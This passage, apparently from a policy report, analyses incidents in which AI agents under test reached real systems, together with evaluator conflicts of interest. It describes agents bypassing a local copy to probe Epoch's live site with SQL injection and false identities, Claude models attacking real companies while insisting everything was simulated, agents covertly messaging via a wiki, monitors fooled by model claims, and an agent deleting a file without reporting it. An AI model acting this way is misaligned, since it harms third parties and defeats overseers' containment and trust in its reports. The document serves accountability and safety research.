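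A tester that tries to provoke misbehaviour also has less excuse for weak containment. Irregular could say that a model accessing a real site was a rare accident. But misbehaviour is one of the results an alignment tester is looking for, so the test environment has to be safe even if the model misbehaves in every run.

### The local copy and the return to the live site

Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of Epoch's website. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the live site's IP address, and went back to the live site. They did this twice, which fits Epoch's count of three events if the first was the original visit.

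The detail about the numerical address suggests that Trajectory had redirected only the site's name. Inside the test, the name led to the copy, but a computer can also contact a server directly by its number. A firewall that let the agents connect only to the copy would have blocked this route. If the agents used the same route both times, Trajectory had not blocked it after their first return.

This incident falls somewhere between a misconfiguration and a sandbox escape. The internet connection was open, as it was in Irregular's tests, so the agents did not have to break through a closed barrier. They did, however, get around an obstacle that Trajectory had put in their way.

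The agents' behaviour also rules out for them the most common defence of the models in the Irregular cases, that they mistook a real website for part of a simulation. These agents could tell the copy from the original and went to the original. They may have thought that visiting a public website was allowed, which it ordinarily is, but that doesn't explain the attempted injection or the false identities.

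Anthropic had a milder case of the same problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In both cases the tester had provided a substitute for a real site but left the real site accessible. A substitute reduces the agent's need to go elsewhere, but it may no longer do so once it breaks or the agent discovers that it is a substitute.

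### The lapse in supervision

Trajectory reported a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. A company that runs risky tests has to expect staff absences. It could require a named deputy for every run, or use software that stops a run when nobody confirms they are watching.

Supervision mattered more after the first event. When Trajectory moved the agents to a copy, it presumably knew that they had been probing Epoch's site, so a return to the live site was the obvious thing to watch for. It was also easy to detect, because an agent assigned to the copy had no legitimate reason to contact the live server. An automatic alarm on that address would have worked whether or not the manager was there.

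### Who ordered the test and whether Epoch had agreed

Epoch's title calls the test a "third-party alignment evaluation". In this field, "third-party" usually means someone other than the model's developer ran the test, whoever paid for it. Neely does not name a client.

Whether a developer ordered the test affects how much credit Trajectory deserves for its openness. If one did, under terms like OpenAI's, which require written approval before a tester publishes, then the developer must have agreed to the report and may have influenced it. If Trajectory ran the test on its own initiative, it was free to publish, and its report is weaker evidence of how a tester would behave with a large customer to protect.

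Epoch almost certainly had not agreed to be a target. The title of its account refers to "attempted exploits", and Epoch responded by proposing that testers obtain informed consent. Without that agreement, the agents' actions against Epoch's site were not red-teaming. Trajectory may not have intended the site to be a target either. But if the task involved benchmark answers that an agent might expect Epoch to hold, Trajectory could have foreseen that an agent might look for them on Epoch's website.

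### What each side could know

Neely reports no factual dispute between the two organisations, though his essay is short and he may have left one out. The main elements of the two accounts are consistent. The accounts are most useful where they cover different subjects, because each organisation had evidence that the other lacked.

| Question | Trajectory's evidence | Epoch's evidence |
|---|---|---|
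| What instructions the agents had | The prompts | None |
| Whether they knew they were back on the live site | Their reasoning, in the transcripts | Only the requests that arrived |
| What they tried on the site | The commands they sent | The server's logs |
| Whether they obtained private data | What the site sent back to them | The logs, and knowledge of which data was private |
| Why nobody stopped them in time | Staffing records and alerts | None |

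Epoch could have accurately reported an attack on its website without knowing that the task was impossible or that a manager was on leave, so the explanation of the causes depends on Trajectory's account of itself. Neely says that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, and the facts he gives are unflattering. They include the agents' return after the move to a copy, which showed that the first remedy had failed.

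Epoch is a better source than Trajectory on whether the incident caused damage. When Google said that Gemini had done no harm to three companies, it was describing break-ins by its own model. Here, the assurance came from Epoch, which owned the affected site and had no obvious reason to protect Trajectory. Epoch did have a reputational reason to deny a data leak, and logs may be incomplete. But if Epoch had wrongly denied a leak, Trajectory's transcripts could have revealed the error.

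Neely also mentions "a planted honeypot", a decoy that attracts intruders and records what they do, but doesn't say who planted it. If Epoch planted it, Epoch had a record made specifically to track intruders, which would be better evidence of the agents' behaviour than ordinary server logs.

Because the two organisations published on the same day, readers could compare both versions at once, instead of waiting weeks for the next announcement as they had with Irregular's customers. But the timing suggests that the organisations had been in contact, and they may have seen each other's drafts. Sharing drafts helps to correct mistakes, though it also makes agreement between the reports weaker confirmation than if each had been written separately.

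### Why a tester confesses when the other side will publish

Neely argues that "the certainty that the other party would publish" disciplined both organisations. The argument can be written as a calculation. Suppose a tester that admits a mistake loses *A* in business and reputation. If it leaves the mistake out and someone else reveals it, it loses *A* plus a further *E*, because it now looks dishonest as well as careless. If the chance of that is *r*, a tester that hides the mistake loses *r* × (*A* + *E*) on average, so it loses less by admitting the mistake whenever *r* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *E*).

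With invented figures of $100,000 for *A* and $300,000 for *E*, the tester should admit the mistake if the chance of exposure is above 25%.

| Who could reveal the mistake | Chance of exposure | Average cost of hiding it | Cost of admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affected party that plans to publish | 95% | $380,000 | $100,000 |
| An affected party that has not noticed | 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 |
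| Nobody outside the tester | 1% | $4,000 | $100,000 |

The threshold depends heavily on how much customers punish concealment. If being caught cost only $20,000 extra, honesty would be the less expensive choice only if exposure were more than 83% likely. Irregular wrote that it had waited for comments from all relevant customers when Google had not yet spoken, and it suffered no visible loss of business as a result. This suggests that *E* may be small in this market. If so, a tester has a financial reason to be candid only when the affected party is almost certain to publish.

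This explains only part of Trajectory's report. Epoch could reveal the attempted injection and the impersonation because they happened on its own site, but it could not have known about the medical leave unless someone told it. On Neely's theory, Trajectory had little reason to mention the leave, yet it did. Perhaps it wanted a reputation for honesty, which is useful to a company that sells judgements about whether models can be trusted. The leave is also a sympathetic explanation, which may have sounded better than offering none once the attack was going to be public anyway.

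How Epoch found out also matters. If Epoch noticed the agents and traced them to Trajectory, the threat of publication came from outside. If Trajectory told Epoch, its own honesty created the threat, and the theory can't explain why Trajectory was honest.

Neely compares these reports with the records that insurers paid for long before governments regulated the same risks. In the nineteenth century, marine insurers funded Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. The comparison leaves out that those insurers had to pay when a ship sank or a building burned, which gave them a financial reason to keep demanding good information. Nobody with money at stake is known to have demanded the reports from Trajectory and Epoch, and the next two organisations involved in such an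 incident may not write any.

### When the affected party cannot act as a check

Epoch studies AI, has an audience for what it publishes, and could announce that the attack had obtained nothing private. Most organisations that an agent might attack lack at least one of these advantages.

Many organisations will not notice a break-in, just as the first two that Anthropic contacted about its break-ins had not. They will almost certainly not publish an account until someone tells them about it.

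Others may notice an attack but be unable to tell who is behind it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that agents had used a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The agents tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA in May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. The researchers made this public on 23 September and linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Because the agents went through the security service, the targets' logs would probably have shown that service instead of the tester.

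Even specialists can't always identify the model or operator behind an incident. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public list kept by the nonprofit lab where several of these researchers work, includes two entries from October 2026 marked "Model and operator unknown". Those entries concern unusual searches, not break-ins, but a target that wanted to complain would have the same difficulty. Testers could easily remedy this by having their agents identify themselves and give a contact address in every web request. The tester's network would have to add this information, because a misbehaving agent might remove it.

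Keeping victims anonymous also protects the tester, even when the developer knows whom its model attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by September the company had notified all the parties affected by its four incidents. But the victims of the tests in Irregular's environments remain unnamed, so reporters and researchers can't ask them whether the developers' accounts are accurate.

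Some victims are free to speak but would rather not, because they would have to tell their customers that their security was poor. The Record reports that Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords and endpoints that required no login. Other victims may have signed a settlement that requires silence, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The victims most willing to publish are therefore likely to be those that kept the attacker out, as Epoch did, so victims' accounts may be the weakest check where the damage is greatest. Hugging Face is an important exception, because it disclosed a successful break-in before it knew whose models were responsible.

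Where the affected party says nothing, the developer usually decides what to report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents had taken over a wiki to exchange messages. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now choose how, when and what to disclose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Victims are one of these few sources, but whether a victim publishes depends on who it happens to be.

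### Epoch's three standards applied to its own case

According to Neely, Epoch wants every evaluation firm, at a minimum, to get informed consent before a test, actively monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

A consent rule would have made the biggest difference after the first event. Before that, Trajectory could say that it had not meant to involve Epoch. Afterwards, it knew that its agents were interested in the site, and it would have needed Epoch's agreement to let them continue while they could still reach the live site. Epoch could have refused, or offered a separate test server and a person to call. Informed consent would also have required telling Epoch that the task was impossible and that the agents had been told never to give up, because accepting visits from such agents is a much bigger commitment than accepting them from an ordinary browsing agent.

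The rule is hard to apply to an agent with free access to the web, which may visit thousands of sites that nobody could name in advance, so no tester can ask all their owners. Taken strictly, the standard therefore requires a tester to block every site whose owner has not agreed, at least in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This would have prevented all three events and the break-ins from Irregular's environments. A looser rule that covered only intended targets would not have prevented the break-ins, because nobody had intended to attack a real company. However, blocking these sites would make the test less realistic.

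Monitoring could have limited the first event and probably prevented most of the other two. Attempted SQL injections often follow recognisable patterns, so software can flag them, but some probing would have happened before anyone reacted. After the move to the copy, an automatic stop could have cut off an agent at its first connection to the live server. Monitoring would have needed to be active, because a log that a manager reads after returning from leave does not protect anybody. AISI's test went on for three days before an alert led its staff to intervene.

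Requiring full reporting would have changed the least in this case, because both organisations already did it voluntarily. The timing might have mattered, though. If "afterwards" means after each event rather than at the end of the whole test, Epoch would have heard about the first visit in time to block the agents or watch for their return. The requirement would have made a much bigger difference for Irregular, whose post-mortem gave neither the number of break-ins nor their dates.

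Epoch can't enforce any of this, and according to Hoefer, the practices for handling incidents that three US agencies published in October are also voluntary. But the consent standard could give the reporting standard some force. A website owner that agrees to take part in a test can insist in its contract on prompt notice of anything that goes wrong and on the right to publish its own account. Organisations that an agent reaches without their agreement have no such contract and still depend on the tester to tell them.

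## How Anthropic's first account changed, and what outside investigators may publish

Anthropic's report of 30 July 2026 was the most precise account any developer gave of the break-ins from Irregular's environments. On 9 September, Anthropic added an incident its first search had missed and withdrew its main conclusion about why the models had attacked real companies.

### The incident that the first search missed

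In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents, and corrected the count before METR published anything.

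The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about seven months. Anthropic has not studied this run as closely as the other incidents, partly because the model is older and was trained differently. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the January incident was no more severe than the others.

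Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". There may still have been milder ones, like the mistaken visa applications.

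Finding four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. If a search misses a fraction *m* of all incidents, it finds four out of four with probability (1 − *m*)^4, so a search that missed three in ten would still find all four about 24% of the time. Another reason for caution is that Claude did the reading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The large search did catch that run, but it might have missed a similar one that Anthropic didn't already know about.

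| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs with a break-in | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest known break-in | April | January |
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Diagnosis | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness |

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

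The evidence is most detailed for Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a harmful software package. Anthropic took each result the model had received during the test and showed it, without the rest of the run, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the test, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

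This comparison doesn't prove bias by itself, because Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and anyone who trusts such a statement will discount realistic details. But that trust should weaken as evidence accumulates. To use invented figures, suppose the model began 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each realistic result was twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent results, the odds would be 2^10 to 99, or about 10 to 1, in favour of the real internet. The actual results were not independent, because one elaborate simulation could produce them all, so the shift should have been smaller. Mythos 5's answers shifted in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged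 that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did.

Replays gave better evidence because they separated what the model wrote from what it did. Anthropic restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and it added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test stayed at about 45%. If the attack had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

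Mythos 5's answers were also inconsistent. When an answer acknowledged some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why the model was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model reversed its answer and replied that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Its answers acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when it was told that its operators would not read them.

The internal research model looks better than Mythos 5 but worse than it did in July, when Anthropic praised its decision to stop. In replays from the point where the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that fails to stop once is likely to fail again, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know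 which assumption is closer to the truth.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was real, but assumed it had permission to attack and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often.

Anthropic produced all these results itself. AI models graded most of the answers, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But these tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive. The replays are more reliable because they compare the same model under different conditions, and grading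 errors should affect both conditions about equally.

### How much the open connection explains

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The wrong setting explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them, sometimes after recognising that the companies were real.

A later experiment helps to separate the two. Anthropic built a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. All three models had the same set-up, though Anthropic says uncertainty about it makes the figures hard to interpret. Even the lower rate is far too high for a testing firm to rely on a model to avoid harmful actions.

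On 14 August, Irregular wrote that the incident showed nothing notable about the models' behaviour. Anthropic, its customer, had not yet revised its July diagnosis, so Irregular's view was fairly close to the one Anthropic had published.

The new diagnosis also exposes a gap in Anthropic's pre-release checks, which had not revealed misalignment this severe. The checks had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Irregular's open connection accidentally created that situation.

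The July version made Anthropic's models look better, so Anthropic had some reason to prefer it. This makes the September version more believable. But the revision also partly serves Anthropic's interests, because it presents the newest models as improved, and Anthropic cites the difficulty of such testing to support its call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

Anthropic's first report was wrong mainly in its interpretation. Anthropic had warned in July that the report reflected its understanding at the time and that it would update the details if they changed. A company that reports within a week, as Anthropic did, can usually establish what its model did and to whom, but Anthropic needed another six weeks of experiments to find out why. Companies would mislead readers less if they didn't commit to a cause in their early reports.

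### METR's investigation of the incidents

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

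These terms meet much of what METR asked for in July, when it set out how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, and interview staff. It also wanted them to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

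If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates did not include a report on these incidents. The list omits some of METR's work, such as its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, so a report may have been published elsewhere, but there is no sign that the findings are public. METR published the Hugging Face investigation on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That investigation was "brief", according to its title, and METR may be attempting more in Anthropic's case. For now, the public has only Anthropic's word for the September diagnosis, apart from what readers can check in the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic released.

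METR's agreement is with Anthropic, and Irregular has not announced a similar one. METR can examine what the models did and what Anthropic's staff knew. It may learn much less about why Irregular's connection stayed open for months, or whether the firm's other environments had the same fault, because Irregular holds the most important records on those questions.

### Vetoes, redactions and delays

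An investigator's access is of little use to the public if the company can suppress the findings. The terms of recent assessments differ a good deal:

| Assessment | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, published 20 October | Veto |
| METR's reports on research acceleration at Anthropic, published 5 November | May remove any non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did |
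| METR staff working inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | No veto, but may require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | May remove confidential information and ask for delays |

A veto is the most damaging of these powers because readers may never learn that the company used it. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and developers block three of the unfavourable ones. Six of the seven published reports (86%) are then favourable, compared with 60% of all ten, even though everything published is true.

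METR's October review shows that a veto doesn't always prevent criticism. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic allowed this criticism to be published, as a company that wants a reputation for openness has reason to do, but an evaluator that knows about the veto may soften its draft to avoid a dispute.

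Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gave up some of its control over one team of outside evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

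Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and share reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic also says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. A testing firm with only four large customers would struggle to meet the second condition, however honest its staff.

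OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay. These terms are clearly better than OpenAI's earlier contract language, which required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. But a delay can do harm after a break-in, when other testers need to know quickly whether to check their own networks. An agreed scope can also keep a subject out of the report without redaction.

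### What readers of a redacted report take on trust

METR's November work at Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up AI development. It was unrelated to the break-ins, but it shows what can happen when an evaluator gets deep access and the company keeps broad redaction rights.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

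According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

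Readers still have some numbers. On Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From these figures alone, readers can't tell whether the growth rate rose slightly or nearly tripled. To settle on "about twice", they have to trust METR's weighing of the hidden material, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations. They also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR the right data and removed only trade secrets.

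In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, accepts that outsiders generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. To judge those questions for themselves, they need to see the evidence. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra concedes that the Hugging Face report did not fully meet this standard, since METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

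Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off. The company's worry about competitors is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against letting a second evaluator read the same evidence under the same duty of confidentiality.

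Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct a company's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned about the difference in wording only because someone who had read both versions was free to write about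 it.

The same kind of redaction could weaken METR's report on the break-ins. METR should be able to describe what a model did to an outside company without naming the victim, since this is unlikely to be a trade secret. The causes are harder to publish. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. If METR finds one, the evidence will probably be details about training, the kind of information Anthropic considers useful to competitors.

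### METR's report on its own tests

METR also tests AI agents, so it has to report on its own tests. On 31 August, METR (2026) stated that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update soon. As of 23 November, its list of updates did not include one.

METR's statement deserves the same caution as Anthropic's first count, and it doesn't give the number of runs or explain how the scan was done. METR doesn't charge the developers it assesses, so it has no customers to lose, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on its reputation for rigour, and a break-in during one of its own tests would be especially embarrassing because it investigates such incidents in other organisations' tests.

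The rest of the August post concerned two attacks on METR by outsiders. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information. It called both attacks near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, since the attackers were unlikely to publish anything.

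The exposed endpoint was a misconfiguration, the same kind of fault that METR is now investigating at Anthropic's testing partner. METR's own security matters more as its access grows, because staff who can read the confidential material of several competing developers are an attractive target. A leak could lead those developers to withdraw the access METR's investigations depend on.

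## Firms that score their customers, sell them protection or are bought by them

Gray Swan and Scale AI, unlike METR, sell services to AI developers. In late 2026, both published safety results for models made by current or potential customers. They also sell fixes for the weaknesses they find. Other testing firms now belong wholly or partly to an AI developer or a security vendor. Any of these arrangements could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

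### How Gray Swan scores cheating

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models, on 1 December 2026. It has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, on subjects ranging from help with chemical weapons to flattery of users. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every version of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

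Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so each scenario is worth 4 percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%. The order near the top therefore depends heavily on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. However, changing one or two scenarios would not plausibly close the gap between the best model and the worst.

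Gray Swan publishes the results for each model and environment for free, so anyone can check whether a single environment accounts for a bad score. It keeps the test tasks private for a good reason, since a model that has trained on them will look better than it is, but this prevents readers from judging whether a scenario is fair. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file may have been careless rather than dishonest, depending on what it knew about that team, and readers would need the task and the transcript to tell.

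### Whether Gray Swan favours its customers

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also says it keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them comparisons with rival models and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

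A firm that sells to some of the companies it ranks has a reason to score its customers leniently. It may also gain from scoring other companies harshly, because a developer with a poor public score might buy a private test to find out how to improve it.

Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI, whose models took the first four places in the cheating test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, presented the results in an interview with TechCrunch. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* described him in June 2026 as a member of OpenAI's board. Neither Faisal nor InternetUA mentioned the board seat. There is no evidence that Kolter influenced the scores, but his board seat is relevant to how far readers should trust the ranking.

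Other results make it less likely that Gray Swan simply adjusts scores to favour particular companies. It worked with the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 new safety benchmarks, but Nvidia's model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did worst on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The chance that at least one attack in a series of 15 would succeed against it was 94.3%. Two Google models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, but another Google model had the worst result for cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than some of Google's models.

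Customers could still gain an advantage even if the scoring is honest. Gray Swan's private clients can get transcripts and raw data from attacks on their models, and the public competitions that supply attacks for this private work also supply them for the tracker. A client can therefore train its model to resist attacks much like the tracker's. Some of the improvement would be real, because the model would also resist such attacks outside the tracker, but its rank could overstate how well it resists unfamiliar ones.

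To detect this, someone would need to compare a developer's scores before and after it became a client, and check them against results from an unrelated tester. Gray Swan's front page doesn't list its clients, so outsiders would have to infer them from system cards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best candidate for the unrelated tester. It measures cheating with an automated monitor that reads each run, and calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra often attacked outsiders in simulations is far less flattering to OpenAI than Gray Swan's score for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two organizations tested different models on different tasks, so their findings don't contradict each other.

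### Scale AI's unnamed models

Scale AI's results on computer attacks are harder to check than Gray Swan's. Oathout and colleagues had people write the 1,849 requests, which covered eight kinds of attacker skill and used 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate. An AI judge marked an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

Oathout and colleagues refer to "the leading open-weight model" and "the two best" when they summarise the results, without naming any of the six models. A reader can't tell whether the two best came from Scale's customers. They do disclose that Scale does red-teaming for leading AI developers, other companies and public bodies, so readers know that a conflict may exist but not which results it might affect. One advantage of leaving out the names is that the firm can't use the result to flatter a client.

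The design probably makes models look safer than they are because each request was a single message, while real attackers, as Oathout and colleagues point out, split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, which is closer to how attackers work. Scale's use of a less realistic test suggests that it was not seeking the most alarming result.

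Its main comparison, between open and closed models, is more convenient for Scale. A week after reporting that an open-weight model was the most compliant, the firm published an account of how it had trained open-weight models to refuse more. The gap is still plausible, because developers often run closed models behind filters, while a company that downloads an open model has to add its own.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, tests closed models through their developers' services and open models on its own machines, without filters. It gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, so a model can't top the ranking by refusing everything. The ranking looks like a useful outside check, but one of its five tests is adapted from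 Scale's benchmark FORTRESS, and industry partners helped to identify the harms it covers. Gray Swan, Scale, HiddenLayer and the network company Cisco supported the risk classification published with the ranking, as did Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models. An error in how these companies think about risk could therefore appear in several rankings at once, and the agreement between the rankings would make it look correct.

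### Selling both the test and the repair

Gray Swan sells Shade, software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses, and Cygnal, which monitors the system in use and blocks attacks. Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* markets them together, Shade for use before release and Cygnal for afterwards. For makers of open-weight models, the firm also offers training that changes the model itself. Scale sells red-teaming and also trains models to be safer. Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a red-teaming tool to AI Defense, its security product for companies' AI systems, according to Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026).

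More firms may combine testing with protection. In its investor research report *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Sacra expects the market to favour companies that do.

There are good reasons for one firm to sell both testing and protection. The people who found a weakness often know best how to fix it, and a customer with a long list of faults and no remedy is not much safer than before. But such a firm benefits when a customer scores badly before buying protection and well afterwards, and it usually measures both results itself.

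Scale's work for Nvidia shows how this can affect the presentation of results. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes extra safety training for two of Nvidia's open-weight models. Scale picked four kinds of risk where open models scored poorly or no public benchmark existed. One was help with dangerous acts such as building a weapon, which FORTRESS measures with 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Scale wrote the benchmark, supplied some of the training data and measured the improvement:

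| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on FORTRESS | Before training | After training |
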